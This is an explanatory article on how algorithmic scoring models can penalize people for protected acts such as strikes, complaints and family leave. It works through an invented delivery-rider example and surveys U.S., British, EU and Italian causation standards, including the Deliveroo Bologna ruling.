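# Certifying that a model does not penalize people for exercising protected rights

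## Protected acts and the ways a model can penalize them

Many laws forbid employers, lenders and other organizations from punishing people for using a legal right. A worker may strike, complain of discrimination or take family leave, and a borrower may dispute a bill. The organization may not respond with an adverse decision, one that leaves the person worse off, such as a dismissal, a refusal or a lower place in a queue. Lawyers call the punishment retaliation and the act that provoked it protected activity. Retaliation law developed around human decision makers, whose motives a court could examine, but software, which has no motives, now produces many of the scores and rankings that managers and lenders use. Certifying that a scoring model does not penalize protected activity requires comparing its results for people who used a right with the results the same people would have had if they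 had not used it.

### What counts as protected activity

The U.S. Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces the federal laws against discrimination at work. Its *Enforcement Guidance on Retaliation and Related Issues* (2016) divides a retaliation claim into a protected activity, a materially adverse action by the employer, and a causal connection between the two. How strong that connection must be varies by law. Under the laws the EEOC enforces, protected activity means taking part in a discrimination proceeding or opposing discrimination. Other laws protect other acts, so more generally a protected activity is any act that the law forbids others to punish.

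Strikes are the oldest of the four examples that matter most for scoring models. Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act covers them, whether or not the workers have a union. *NLRA and the Right to Strike*, a guide from the National Labor Relations Board, which administers the Act, cites a 1962 Supreme Court case in which an employer could not lawfully fire non-union workers for walking out because their workplace was too cold. Protection depends on the strike's purpose, timing and conduct. Workers usually lose protection if they break a no-strike clause in their contract or follow a plan to strike, return and strike again.

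A discrimination complaint can be informal and need not use legal terms, according to the EEOC, as long as the circumstances show that the person is objecting to possible discrimination. Going with a coworker to human resources to file a complaint probably qualifies, as does answering an employer's questions about someone else's complaint.

The federal regulation *Protection for employees who request leave or otherwise assert FMLA rights* (eCFR) bars employers from using leave under the Family and Medical Leave Act (FMLA) as a "negative factor" in hiring, promotion or discipline. It also bars them from counting that leave under a no-fault attendance policy, which penalizes every absence regardless of cause.

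In lending, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination against people for exercising, in good faith, any right under the Consumer Credit Protection Act. The FDIC's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA)* (2024), a chapter of the bank regulator's examination manual, lists this ground alongside others such as race, religion and sex. An archived Consumer Financial Protection Bureau page, *I just started a new business and tried to get a mortgage loan*, gives filing a billing dispute with a card issuer as an example of such a right. It is less clear whether disputing an entry in a credit record counts, and at least one lender has won a case about such disputes.

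Exercising a protected right does not make a person immune from discipline. The EEOC says employers may still discipline or dismiss someone who has complained if their reasons are legitimate and unrelated to the complaint. A low score for someone who went on strike is therefore not proof that the model penalized them for striking.

### How an act differs from a status

Anti-discrimination law is better known for protecting people's characteristics than their actions, but Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 protects both, as the U.S. Supreme Court explained in *Burlington Northern Santa Fe Railway Co. v. White* (2006). One provision forbids employment discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Another protects people who have made a charge, testified, assisted or participated in a Title VII proceeding. Most research on fairness in machine learning has dealt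 with race and sex, and its methods cannot be applied unchanged to protected acts.

Because a protected act such as a strike happens at a particular time, an auditor can compare the same worker's records from before and after it. Race almost never allows such a comparison. The comparison is imperfect because other things in the worker's life and in the business change over the same weeks.

People also choose their acts, at least in part. A worker does not choose a serious illness but does decide whether to ask for leave, and penalizing that worker for asking can deter the next person who falls ill. The prohibitions exist in large part because of this deterrent effect, which also explains why the law can cover penalties for acts that have not happened yet. When the NLRB explained a complaint against Boeing, it cited a 1989 decision about an employer that had selected potential strikers for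 layoff. The Board had held that disfavouring employees who were likely to strike was coercive discrimination. A model that forecasts who will strike could produce the same result on a larger scale.

Testing whether a model penalizes people for a protected act requires a record of who did it, and for many protected acts no such record exists. Employers usually keep dates of approved leave, but a complaint made aloud to a supervisor may go unrecorded. A strike may appear in the files only as an absence or a cancelled shift, with nothing to show whether it was lawful.

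### What a scoring model does

A scoring model is a rule that turns facts about a person, called inputs, into a number, called a score. In a learned model, a computer works out the rule from past cases. Each case pairs a person's inputs with a training label, the outcome the builder wants to predict, such as whether a borrower repaid or what rating a manager gave. The training program adjusts the weight on each input to bring the scores as close to the labels as it can. An input can receive weight simply because it correlates with the label, even if nobody knows why it does. The organization then sets a threshold and treats people who score at or above it differently from those who score below it.

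Consider a delivery platform that ranks its riders by reliability. Its model has a single input, the number of late cancellations in a rider's recent record:

Score = 100 − 5 × late cancellations

Riders who score 90 or above book their shifts before everyone else. The score is calculated the same way whether the weight of 5 comes from training on past shifts or from a manager's guess. Ana has one ordinary late cancellation, Ben has four and Cleo has none. All three then join a lawful strike, which adds two late cancellations to each record.

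| Rider | Ordinary late cancellations | Score without the strike | Score with the strike | Books first without the strike | Books first with the strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 95 | 85 | yes | no |
| Ben | 4 | 80 | 70 | no | no |
| Cleo | 0 | 100 | 90 | yes | yes |

The strike lowers each rider's score by ten points, although the model has no input for strikes. Only Ana loses her priority. Ben had none before the strike, and Cleo keeps hers because her score lands exactly on the threshold. An auditor would find all three riders harmed by comparing scores, but only Ana by comparing who books first.

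Cleo and Ben are treated the same as before, but both are worse off. Cleo could have cancelled late twice for ordinary reasons and kept her priority, and now a single late cancellation would end it. Ben would have reached 90 once two cancellations dropped off his record, and now four must drop off. A colleague who worked through the strike and cancelled late twice for ordinary reasons scores 90 and books ahead of Ana, who has only one ordinary cancellation.

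The riders are invented, but a court in Bologna ruled on a ranking of Deliveroo riders with a similar structure. The example assumes that the law protects the strike. But *Data Laws at Work* (2025), an essay in the *Yale Law Journal*, explains that platforms often treat their workers as self-employed contractors, outside the protection of established employment and labour law.

### Five routes to a penalty

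The most direct way to penalize a protected act is to make it an input to the model. The platform could add a column for strike days and give it a negative weight. In lending, a rule that stops an application whenever the credit report shows a dispute works the same way. Pentagon Federal Credit Union suspended a home equity application because the credit report showed five disputes, according to the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Lender's Requirement of Dispute-Free Credit Report Does Not Violate ECOA* (2018). The court found, however, that the applicant had exercised no right under the relevant Act. This kind of penalty is the easiest to find, because anyone with the list of inputs and their weights can see it.

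Deleting the column may change little if other inputs reveal the act. An input that can stand in for a protected act is called a proxy. Whole Foods, the grocery chain that Amazon owns, has used heat maps to estimate which of its stores were most likely to unionize. According to press reports cited in Mignucci's *Extraordinary Times, Extraordinary Measures* (2025), the company used more than two dozen metrics, including staff turnover, racial diversity, calls to a human resources tipline and distance to a union office. The maps rated stores, and Mignucci's account does not show that they lowered any individual's score. But comparable data about individuals could let a model single out likely organizers without any field for union membership. On the delivery platform, a rider's location on the day of the strike might similarly indicate whether they took part.

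Ana lost her place in a different way, through a trace, which is a recorded consequence of the act, like her two extra cancellations. A trace lowers the score because the model counts that kind of event against everyone, so the model does not have to infer that a strike took place. No-fault attendance plans did this long before machine learning. SHRM, an association of human resources professionals, describes a U.S. Labor Department example in which a worker named Jaime returned from protected leave to find three negative attendance points. His employer gave points for every absence and could fire anyone who passed ten in a year. The department said the employer had to remove the points for the leave, even if it applied the plan uniformly.

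Holland & Hart's *When Neutral AI Metrics Aren't*, a law firm's commentary, applies the same reasoning to software: if an absence lowers the inputs, the employer may be penalizing the leave even though no input mentions it. How much an absence lowers a score depends on how the organization calculates it. Mignucci reports that Whole Foods gives workers who pick online orders a units-per-hour score. If the company divides only by hours worked, a week of leave doesn't change the score. A monthly total of items picked would fall with every day away.

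The penalty can also enter through the training labels. Suppose that dispatchers at the delivery platform gave poor ratings to riders who had complained of discrimination, and that the platform trained a new model to predict those ratings. The model would put negative weight on whatever distinguished those riders, perhaps a high number of messages to the support desk. A rider who complained next year would then score badly even if all those dispatchers had left. Greater accuracy would not help, because a model that predicted the ratings perfectly would reproduce the retaliation. Research on hiring and pay suggests that automated systems may replicate older discrimination embedded in their data, according to *Data Laws at Work*. There is much less evidence that this has happened with retaliation.

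Finally, a person may decline to hand over data. The model's builder can fill the blank with a zero, fill it with an average or treat "missing" as an input with its own weight. If a rider turns off location sharing and the software enters zero kilometres ridden, the rider appears to have been idle. How a model treats a refusal is a separate question from whether the law protects it. Lending law protects one narrow kind of refusal. The FDIC manual notes that a creditor may not consider an applicant's decision to withhold their race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. *Data Laws at Work* describes opting out of an employer's data processing as effectively impossible without leaving the job, so workers seldom get the chance to leave a field blank.

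These routes can combine. Biased ratings lead a model to penalize people only if some input distinguishes those whom the raters punished from everyone else, so the label route usually needs a proxy as well. Builders often start by removing the protected act from the list of inputs, but this closes only the direct route.

### Where organizations use such scores

*When 'Bossware' Manages Workers* (Tung, Sonn and colleagues, 2025), a report for the National Employment Law Project, a workers' rights group, describes ride-hail and delivery apps that evaluate workers on how quickly and how often they accept offers. The apps also count customer reviews and unsubstantiated complaints, and a bad evaluation can lock a worker out altogether. According to *Data Laws at Work*, employers in warehousing, hospitality, healthcare and education have since adopted similar systems for hiring, pay, discipline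 and dismissal.

It is uncertain how common scores with thresholds are. Tung and colleagues call prevalence difficult to measure, and cite a 2024 survey in which two-thirds of the workforce experienced digital monitoring and one-third had their tasks and schedules managed automatically. Those shares cover far more than scores with thresholds, since the second would include workers whose shifts are planned by software that never ranks anyone.

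Ortutay and Olson (2026), in *26 Meta employees accuse Mark Zuckerberg of using AI to target 8,000 layoffs*, reported that 26 Meta employees who had taken protected leave sued in July 2026 over their selection for a round of about 8,000 job cuts. They allege that the company relied on activity monitoring, dashboards of AI use and algorithmically assisted rankings, and that an employee on leave cannot accumulate many of these scores. The alleged penalty works through traces, the same mechanism by which Ana lost her priority. One plaintiff also alleges that a manager warned him that taking medical leave would put him on the layoff list. Meta replied that the claims lack merit and that people, not AI, made the decisions.

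Judge William Orrick declined that month to block the dismissals. Wiessner's analysis for Reuters, *Meta employees' lawsuit shows that if AI fires you, proving it is the hard part*, reports that Orrick felt bound to accept Meta's account because the workers, who "were not in the rooms where it happened," had no evidence to rebut it. He was open to reconsidering a longer-lasting order if they could show whether and how Meta had used AI improperly. Their lawyers answered that Meta holds nearly all the relevant information, and asked current and former employees to come forward with what they knew.

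## What courts require to prove that a protected act caused a decision

Every retaliation law requires a causal link between the protected act and the adverse decision, but the laws differ in how they define that link and who bears the burden of proof. Some require the worker to show that the decision would have been different without the act. Others require only proof that the act contributed to the decision, then let the employer prove that it would have made the same decision anyway. A European directive presumes the link and requires the employer to disprove it.

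American courts use two standards of proof in these cases. Preponderance of the evidence means that a claim is more likely true than not. Clear and convincing evidence is a considerably stricter standard, though less strict than the one for a criminal conviction.

### But-for cause

A but-for cause is a factor without which the decision would have been different. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), a case about workers fired for being gay or transgender, the Supreme Court described the test as changing one thing at a time to see whether the outcome changes. An event can have several but-for causes. The Court's example was a collision that happened because one driver ran a red light and the other failed to signal a turn. An employer therefore cannot escape liability just by naming another factor that also mattered.

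Ana's lost priority has two but-for causes. Without the strike she would have 95 points, and without her one ordinary late cancellation she would have 90, which is just enough to book first. The platform could truthfully say that she would have kept her priority without the late cancellation, but the strike would still be a but-for cause.

Workers who claim retaliation under Title VII must meet this standard by a preponderance of the evidence. The leading authority is the Supreme Court's decision in *Univ. of Tex. Southwestern Med. Ctr. v. Nassar* (2013). Naiel Nassar, a physician of Middle Eastern descent, taught at the university and treated HIV patients at an affiliated hospital. He arranged to leave the university and keep his hospital work, then resigned with a letter that accused his supervisor of harassment and discrimination. The supervisor's boss, who said the letter had publicly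 humiliated the supervisor, opposed the hospital's plan to hire Nassar, and the hospital withdrew its offer. But there was also a reason unrelated to the complaint, since Nassar had been told that an agreement required the hospital to fill such posts from the university's faculty.

The trial judge told the jury that Nassar had to prove only that retaliation was part of the university's motive. On damages, the university then had to prove that it would have acted the same way without that motive. The jury found that it had not proved this and awarded Nassar more than $3.6 million. The Supreme Court set the judgment aside by five votes to four. Under its rule, Nassar had to prove that the university would have acted differently without the retaliatory motive, and the jury's finding that the university had failed to prove otherwise did not establish this.

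The Supreme Court majority relied on the wording and structure of the statute. Title VII forbids retaliation "because" of a complaint, and the Court had already read similar words in the age discrimination law to require but-for causation. Congress had relaxed the standard in 1991, but the Court noted that the amendment lists characteristics such as race and sex and does not mention retaliation.

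Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, dissenting in *University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center v. Nassar* (2013), answered that the amendment covers "any employment practice", and that Title VII classifies retaliation as an unlawful employment practice. The Court's earlier cases had treated punishment for a discrimination complaint as a form of discrimination. Ginsburg also expected juries to have trouble, since workers often bring discrimination and retaliation claims together. Russell (2013) notes in *Details*, a SCOTUSblog report on the decision, that she took the unusual step of reading a summary of her dissent from the bench and called on Congress to overturn the ruling.

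She also objects, in the Federalist Society's summary, that the but-for test makes trial courts decide what would have happened if the employer's thoughts had been different. That is hard when a manager made the decision mentally, but when a scoring formula made it, anyone who has the formula and the records can run it again without the strike. Rerunning it still requires assuming that Ana would not have cancelled for some ordinary reason on the days she was striking.

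### Motivating factor

A motivating factor is one of the reasons for a decision, whether or not it changed the result. The standard grew out of *Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins* (1989), in which an accounting firm refused to make Ann Hopkins a partner. According to a 2015 note in the *Saint Louis University Law Journal*, *University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center v. Nassar*, one partner had suggested "a course at charm school", but the firm also had evidence that she lacked interpersonal skills. Four justices concluded that Hopkins needed to show only that her sex had contributed to the decision. The firm could then avoid liability altogether by proving, by a preponderance of the evidence, that it would have refused her anyway.

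In 1991, Congress kept the first half of that rule and weakened the second. A worker now proves discrimination by showing that a listed characteristic was a motivating factor in the decision, even if other factors were too. An employer that proves it would have made the same decision without that factor still loses the case, but it owes no damages and need not reinstate the worker. The court can declare the practice unlawful, order some changes and award legal fees.

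After *Nassar*, Title VII gives this advantage to people who suffer discrimination but not to people punished for complaining about it. A worker fired after alleging race discrimination may therefore have to meet two different causation standards for the same dismissal. The employer is liable if race was a motivating factor, but not if the complaint was merely a motivating factor.

### The tests for speech and union activity

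The older form of the rule, which gives the employer a complete defence, still applies elsewhere. It comes from *Mt. Healthy City School District v. Doyle* (1977), a free-speech case. An Ohio school board declined to renew the contract of a teacher who had told a radio station about the school's dress code for staff and had also made obscene gestures at students. The Supreme Court required him to show that his protected speech was a substantial or motivating factor in the decision. The board could then defeat the claim by proving, by a preponderance of the evidence, that it would have let him go even if he had not contacted the station. The Court did not want speaking out to make a poorly performing employee harder to dismiss.

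The National Labor Relations Board adopted the same structure for union cases in *Wright Line* (1980), and the Supreme Court approved it three years later. The Board's General Counsel, who prosecutes these cases, must show that union or other protected activity was a motivating factor in the employer's decision. The employer must then prove it would have taken the same action anyway. *Wright Line* applies when a case depends on the employer's motive, so it is the American test that best fits the riders' strike.

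### Contributing factor and *Murray v. UBS*

Whistleblower laws use the same structure but favour the worker more. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, an employee of a public company who reports suspected fraud must prove by a preponderance of the evidence that the report was a contributing factor in the adverse decision, meaning that it played some part in bringing the decision about. The employer can then raise a same-action defence by proving, with clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the report. At least a dozen statutes use this framework, in industries from aviation to trucking, according to *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Anand, Karlan and colleagues, 2025). The petition was written for Trevor Murray, whose suit against the bank UBS became the main test of what "contributing factor" means.

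UBS hired Murray in 2011 to write research on securities backed by commercial mortgages. Federal rules required the research to be independent of the bank's traders. According to *Murray v. UBS Sec., LLC* (2025), a ruling by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, Murray told his supervisor in December 2011 and again in January 2012 that two traders were pressing him to support their business strategies. Two days before the second report, the supervisor, who had recently given Murray a strong review, suggested dismissing him or moving him to the trading desk, where the independence rules would not apply. UBS dismissed him about a month after the second report.

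The bank's lawyers, Scalia, Hungar and colleagues (2025), point instead in *Brief in Opposition* to a $2 billion trading loss in London and a round of cuts in which one executive had to eliminate seven positions. They say the supervisor opposed cutting Murray's job and suggested the transfer to save him.

A jury found for Murray and awarded him $903,300. In 2022 the Second Circuit threw out the verdict because the judge had not told the jury that Murray had to prove UBS acted with retaliatory intent. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed in February 2024. According to the official summary in Justia's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024), the Court took "retaliatory intent" to mean something like animus, or hostility. An employer that treats a whistleblower worse because of the report has discriminated, even if it feels no hostility toward the person. A whistleblower can still use evidence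 of hostility to prove that the report contributed to the decision.

A platform therefore could not defend itself under this law by pointing out that its software has no ill will toward anyone. Justice Samuel Alito wrote separately, however, that a plaintiff must still show an intent to discriminate, and the Court did not address in *Murray* how that requirement would apply to a formula that never mentions the protected act.

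UBS had a second argument, which the Supreme Court left for the lower court. The trial judge had defined a contributing factor as one that "tended to affect in any way" the decision to dismiss Murray. In February 2025 the Second Circuit held, two to one, that this definition was too broad in two respects and set aside the verdict again.

It objected to "tended to" because a general tendency is not an actual cause. Whistleblowing might often get people fired but have played no part in this particular firing. An audit of the delivery platform could have the same problem. Finding that strikers lose their priority more often than other riders would be evidence of a tendency, but it wouldn't establish whether Ben lost anything because of the strike.

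The court rejected the words "affect in any way" because a report can affect a dismissal without helping to cause it. It gave the example of a company that, because of the report, consults its lawyers before dismissing a whistleblower it would have dismissed anyway. Scalia and colleagues pointed to similar evidence from the trial, where a human resources manager had testified that UBS would probably not dismiss someone who had complained until it finished investigating. They argued that, under the judge's wording, a jury could have held UBS liable because the report delayed the firing.

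Judge Myrna Pérez, in dissent, thought no reasonable juror would have read the instruction that way. She wrote that saying something "tended to affect" a particular decision ordinarily means that it pushed the decision in one direction. Murray had never argued that whistleblowers in general get fired, or that UBS had dismissed him on the wrong day. She also defended "in any way" because a report can lead to a dismissal indirectly, for example if the employer first moves the whistleblower into a job that it is more likely to cut.

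Both sides took a contributing factor to be one that makes the adverse decision more likely. They disagreed mainly about whether the judge's words conveyed that meaning.

Murray also argued that any error in the definition was harmless, because the jury had found that UBS had not proved it would have dismissed him anyway. The Second Circuit disagreed because the two steps have different burdens of proof. Jurors might have thought there was a 40 per cent chance that the report had contributed and a 60 per cent chance that UBS would have dismissed Murray regardless. Murray would then fail at the first step, because 40 per cent is less than half, and UBS would fail at the second, because 60 per cent is not clear and convincing. The jury's answer at the second step therefore could not show what it had decided at the first.

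Murray's lawyers asked the Supreme Court to take the case again. Anand and colleagues counted ten other federal appeals courts that had defined a contributing factor with the "tends to affect in any way" wording, eight of them under the provision that governs Sarbanes-Oxley cases. The Labor Department used the same wording, which came from a 1989 congressional statement about a law protecting federal employees, the first law to use the standard. Scalia and colleagues answered that none of those courts had decided whether the phrase belonged in a jury instruction, and that all the cited cases predated the Supreme Court's 2024 decision. They acknowledged in a footnote that the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, had repeated the phrase in 2025, though nobody had asked it to reconsider the wording.

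The Court declined to hear the case on 24 November 2025, according to SCOTUSblog's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2025). The denial left the Second Circuit's reading in force in New York, Connecticut and Vermont without endorsing it, and left the disagreement with other courts unresolved. A trial judge ordered a full retrial in February 2026, but Law360's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC et al* (2026) reports that the suit ended the next month, after the parties reached a settlement in principle.

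### Family leave

The ban in 29 CFR 825.220(c) on treating family leave as a "negative factor" is worded more strictly than any of these tests. It does not require that the factor change the outcome, and it does not mention a same-action defence.

Courts have read the regulation in different ways. In *Bachelder v. America West Airlines* (2001), the Ninth Circuit applied it almost literally. The airline had fired a worker for repeated absences, some of which the law protected, and the court held that she only had to prove that the protected leave was a negative factor in the decision. In *Egan v. Delaware River Port Authority* (2017), the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania and neighbouring states, upheld the regulation but allowed the employer to prove that it would have acted the same way anyway. In *Lapham v. Walgreen Co.* (2023), the Eleventh Circuit went further in the employer's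 favour, requiring but-for causation when a worker claims retaliation for taking leave. A company with staff in several states could therefore face different tests for using the same score in the same way.

### The British and European rules

In Great Britain, section 27 of the Equality Act 2010 forbids "victimisation", which means subjecting someone to a detriment because they have done a protected act, or because the employer believes that they have done or may do one. Protected acts include bringing a discrimination claim and giving evidence in someone else's, but not going on strike. The House of Lords held in *Nagarajan v London Regional Transport* (1999) that the protected act need only have had a significant influence on the decision, and later courts have taken "significant" to mean more than trivial. The worker must first prove facts from which a tribunal could infer victimisation.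 The employer must then prove that the act had no significant influence on the decision.

The British test can also be harder to meet than but-for causation. In *Chief Constable of West Yorkshire Police v Khan* (2001), a sergeant who was suing his force for race discrimination asked for a reference for a job elsewhere. The chief constable refused because anything he wrote might harm his position in the lawsuit. Without the lawsuit, the sergeant would have got his reference, so the suit was a but-for cause. The House of Lords still found no victimisation, because the chief constable was protecting himself in the litigation rather than punishing the sergeant for suing.

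The European Union's Whistleblower Directive (2019) places the heaviest burden on the employer. Under Article 21(5), a person has to establish only that they reported a breach of EU law and then suffered a detriment. The court must presume that the detriment was retaliation, and whoever imposed it must prove that it rested on duly justified grounds. The directive's preamble goes further and says that the employer should have to show that its action was not linked in any way to the report. An employer that had good grounds for its decision might therefore satisfy the article but not the preamble if the report also played some part.

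### Proof from timing and comparison

Few employers write down that they are punishing someone for a complaint, so workers usually rely on circumstantial evidence, most commonly timing. In *Clark County School District v. Breeden* (2001), the Supreme Court said that when timing is the only evidence of causation, the adverse decision must follow the protected activity very closely. It cited with approval cases that had found three or four months too long, and held that a gap of 20 months suggested no causation at all. It also held that an employer's going ahead with something it was already contemplating is not evidence of retaliation.

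Timing is stronger evidence under some whistleblower laws. The statute for federal employees lets them prove that a disclosure was a contributing factor by showing that the official knew of it and acted soon enough afterward that a reasonable person could infer a connection. Anand and colleagues argue that most appeals courts accept similar proof under Sarbanes-Oxley but that the Second Circuit no longer does. Scalia and colleagues reply that the Second Circuit mentioned timing only in a footnote and did not decide the point, which seems the better reading of the opinion.

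When a scoring model makes the decision, timing is weak evidence for or against causation. The platform refuses Ana and Ben early booking right after the strike, but it was already refusing Ben before the strike. A penalty that enters through biased training ratings may not appear until the company trains its next model, perhaps more than a year after the complaint. By then, the gap would look too long to suggest causation under *Breeden*.

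The other common method is to find a comparator, a similar person who did not do the protected act, and check whether the employer treated that person better. In *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973), an aircraft company refused to rehire a Black mechanic who had helped block the roads to its plant in a civil rights protest. The Supreme Court said it would be especially relevant if the company had kept or rehired white employees who had done comparably serious things. The case also set the order of proof that American courts use for circumstantial evidence. The worker presents facts that suggest discrimination or retaliation, the employer gives a lawful reason, and the worker then tries to show that the reason is a pretext. The worker carries the burden of persuasion throughout.

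Whether the strike appears to have caused Ana's refusal depends on which rider she is compared with. Ana would choose a colleague who also had one ordinary late cancellation but worked through the strike, and who therefore has 95 points and books first. The platform would choose someone with three ordinary late cancellations, who has 85 points and is refused just as she is. Both comparisons remove the strike, but only Ana's also removes the cancellations it caused. The Supreme Court's wording in the 2024 *Murray* decision, "an otherwise identical employee who had not engaged in protected activity", could describe either colleague.

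### The three riders under each standard

The table uses Ana's comparison, so points lost for strike cancellations count as reliance on the strike. Courts do not always see a uniform rule that way. The table also assumes that each law protects the strike, although each has its own list of protected acts. The adverse decision is the platform's refusal to let a rider book first.

| Standard | Ana: 95 without the strike, 85 with it | Ben: 80 without, 70 with | Cleo: 100 without, 90 with |
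|---|---|---|---|
| But-for cause (Title VII retaliation) | Wins | Loses | No refusal to challenge |
| Motivating factor (Title VII discrimination) | Wins | Probably wins, but gets no damages | No refusal to challenge |
| Motivating factor with a complete defence (*Mt. Healthy*, *Wright Line*) | Wins | Loses if the platform proves its defence by a preponderance | No refusal to challenge |
| Contributing factor with a same-action defence (Sarbanes-Oxley) | Wins | Loses if the platform's proof is clear and convincing | No refusal to challenge |
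| Negative factor (family leave) | Wins | Deduction unlawful; courts differ on the refusal | Deduction unlawful |
| Victimisation (Great Britain) | Wins | Probably wins | Depends on whether a lower score is a detriment |
| Presumed retaliation (EU directive) | Wins | Unclear | Depends on whether a lower score is a detriment |

Ana wins everywhere because the strike changed her result and the platform has no other ground for refusing her. A same-action defence would therefore fail, whoever has the burden of proof.

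Without the strike, Ben would have had 80 points, still short of the 90 he needed, so the strike was not a but-for cause and he loses under *Nassar*. Under the motivating-factor rule, he can argue that the strike accounted for ten of the thirty points he lost. The platform would answer that it based its decision on whether he reached 90, and he would have fallen short either way. Ben would probably win this argument, since the rule covers factors that contributed to a decision without being decisive, but he would get no damages because the platform would have refused him anyway. In Britain, a third of the lost points looks like more than a trivial influence, though a tribunal could reduce his compensation for the same reason.

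His case under Sarbanes-Oxley is harder at the first step. If the test is "tended to affect in any way", a deduction that lowered his score is probably enough. Under the Second Circuit's reading, the strike must have made the refusal more likely, and he may lose because his four ordinary cancellations already made it certain. Even if he gets past that step, the platform can show that he would have had only 80 points without the strike. His case under the EU directive is uncertain for a similar reason. The four cancellations look like justified grounds for refusing him, but the score the platform used was still linked to the strike.

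All of this assumes that the platform can tell Ben's ordinary cancellations from the ones caused by the strike. Suppose its records show only that he cancelled late six times, with no dates or reasons. To prove that it would have refused him anyway, the platform must show that at least three of the cancellations were ordinary, because two would have left him with 90 points. Evidence that makes this slightly more likely than not would satisfy *Wright Line* but not Sarbanes-Oxley, so Ben could win under Sarbanes-Oxley because the platform kept poor records. Under *Nassar*, the missing records would hurt the rider instead, since Ana would have to prove how many of her own three cancellations came from the strike. The Meta employees who sued over their layoffs found this kind of proof difficult because their employer held the information.

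Cleo still books first, so under most of the standards she has faced no adverse decision that the strike could have caused. The family-leave regulation is the exception because it has a separate rule on no-fault attendance policies. If her two cancellations had been protected leave, the platform would have to remove them from her record even though she had lost nothing yet.

A court could also treat the lower score itself as the adverse decision. Under Title VII, it would apply the Supreme Court's test from *Burlington Northern* and ask whether losing ten points might dissuade a reasonable worker from using the right. If so, the strike is a but-for cause of the adverse decision for all three riders. Ben would then win if he challenged the deduction, although he loses under *Nassar* if he challenges the refusal.

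## When a uniform rule, a proxy or a biased rating counts as retaliation

Ana's case depends on treating the points she lost for strike cancellations as a penalty for striking. The platform would answer that it takes five points from anyone who cancels late, whatever the reason. In 2018 an American court accepted a similar argument from a lender, partly because the lender applied its rule to every applicant. In 2020 an Italian court rejected a similar argument from Deliveroo. The courts were applying different laws, and the biggest difference is whether a law forbids only intentional discrimination or also covers rules that unintentionally harm a protected group.

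### Intentional and indirect discrimination

Discrimination is intentional when someone treats a person worse because of a protected characteristic or act. American lawyers call this disparate treatment. The nearest European term is direct discrimination, which does not require proof of a bad motive.

Indirect discrimination, called disparate impact in American law, occurs when a rule that looks neutral puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage and the organization cannot justify the rule. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), a power company required a high-school diploma and passing scores on two aptitude tests for its better jobs. These requirements excluded far more Black applicants than white ones, and the company could not show that they had anything to do with the work. The Supreme Court held them unlawful without finding that the company had meant to exclude anyone.

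Laws against indirect discrimination mostly protect characteristics, not acts. Title VII's disparate impact provision lists race, colour, religion, sex and national origin, but not complaints. The indirect discrimination rule in Britain's Equality Act covers characteristics such as age and disability, but not the acts covered by the Act's victimisation rule. A company may therefore break neither law if a rule it applies to everyone happens to hurt people who complain. The American ban on counting family leave under a no-fault attendance policy is an exception, because it applies even when the employer enforces the policy evenly.

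American strike law sometimes allows intent to be inferred from the harm itself. In *NLRB v. Erie Resistor Corp.* (1963), a manufacturer gave 20 extra years of seniority to replacement workers and to strikers who came back, which protected them from later layoffs. The company said it needed the scheme to keep its plant running. The Supreme Court held that the labour board could find the scheme unlawful without separate evidence of hostility, because the damage to strikers was so obvious. Ana would have a harder case, because a formula that counts late cancellations does not sort workers by whether they stayed on strike, as the seniority scheme did.

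### The Deliveroo ranking

Deliveroo's Italian riders could log in when work was available or book sessions ahead. According to the Tribunale di Bologna's *Ordinanza* (2021), the court's order of 31 December 2020, booking for the following week opened each Monday in three stages. The best-ranked 15 per cent of riders could book from 11:00, the next 25 per cent from 15:00 and everyone else from 17:00. Each group chose from the sessions that earlier groups had left. One rider testified that he could book up to 40 hours in the first group, 13 to 17 in the second and one or two in the third.

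The ranking used two figures, reliability and participation. Reliability fell when a rider booked a session and did not log in within 15 minutes of its start. Participation measured how often the rider was available from 20:00 to 22:00 between Friday and Sunday, when most customers order. Nothing in the court's order suggests that the ranking was a learned model. Commentators have called the ranking Frank, but Deliveroo told the court that Frank was a separate program for assigning orders.

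Three local unions sued, arguing that a rider who joined a strike would miss a booked session and drop down the ranking. Deliveroo replied that strikers could protect their statistics by logging in and refusing every order. But the app accepted a login only from inside the booked delivery zone. Judge Chiara Zompì held that nobody should have to turn up at work to strike without being penalized. She also thought strikers should not have to cancel a day ahead, because the platform could then replace them and the strike would have no effect.

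The parties also disagreed about late cancellations, which are the trace in Ana's case. Deliveroo said they did not affect the ranking, but its website warned riders that cancelling with less than 24 hours' notice could lower their figures, and its only witness eventually conceded that this was possible. A rider testified that late cancellations had cut his reliability from 86 to 81 per cent and moved him from the second group to the third. Deliveroo never explained how it calculated the figures, and the judge held this against the company because it was the party that had the information.

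Her main objection was that the ranking ignored the reasons for an absence. Deliveroo had said that it neither knew nor wanted to know why riders missed sessions. The ranking therefore treated a rider who stayed away on a whim the same as one who was on strike, ill or caring for a sick child. The Tribunale di Bologna held that treating these situations alike was indirect discrimination.

Deliveroo made two exceptions. If an accident kept a rider from working consecutive shifts, or if the site crashed, staff could run a program that simulated attendance and restored the rider's figures. The judge concluded that the platform could consider why a rider missed a shift when it wanted to, and had chosen not to for strikes. The same correction would fix the worked example, since Ana would book first again once the platform removed her two strike cancellations.

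Once the unions had shown that Deliveroo's system was likely to disadvantage strikers, the company had to prove that the system served a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. It mainly argued that riders were self-employed, which the judge found too abstract to justify anything. She objected that riders had no way to excuse a late cancellation or a missed session by proving a legally protected reason. She did not object to rewarding riders who cancelled early.

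The Italian decree that the unions relied on forbids discrimination on grounds of religion, personal belief, disability, age and sexual orientation, but does not mention strikes. The judge followed a ruling earlier in 2020 by Italy's highest court of appeal that "personal belief" includes union membership and activity. *Behind the scenes of Deliveroo's algorithm* (Purificato, 2021) defends this reading on the ground that striking is one of the ways people exercise union freedom, while noting that some Italian scholars disagree. The reading let the court treat striking as the expression of a protected characteristic and so apply the law on indirect discrimination. A rider who had only queried a payment would find that argument harder to make.

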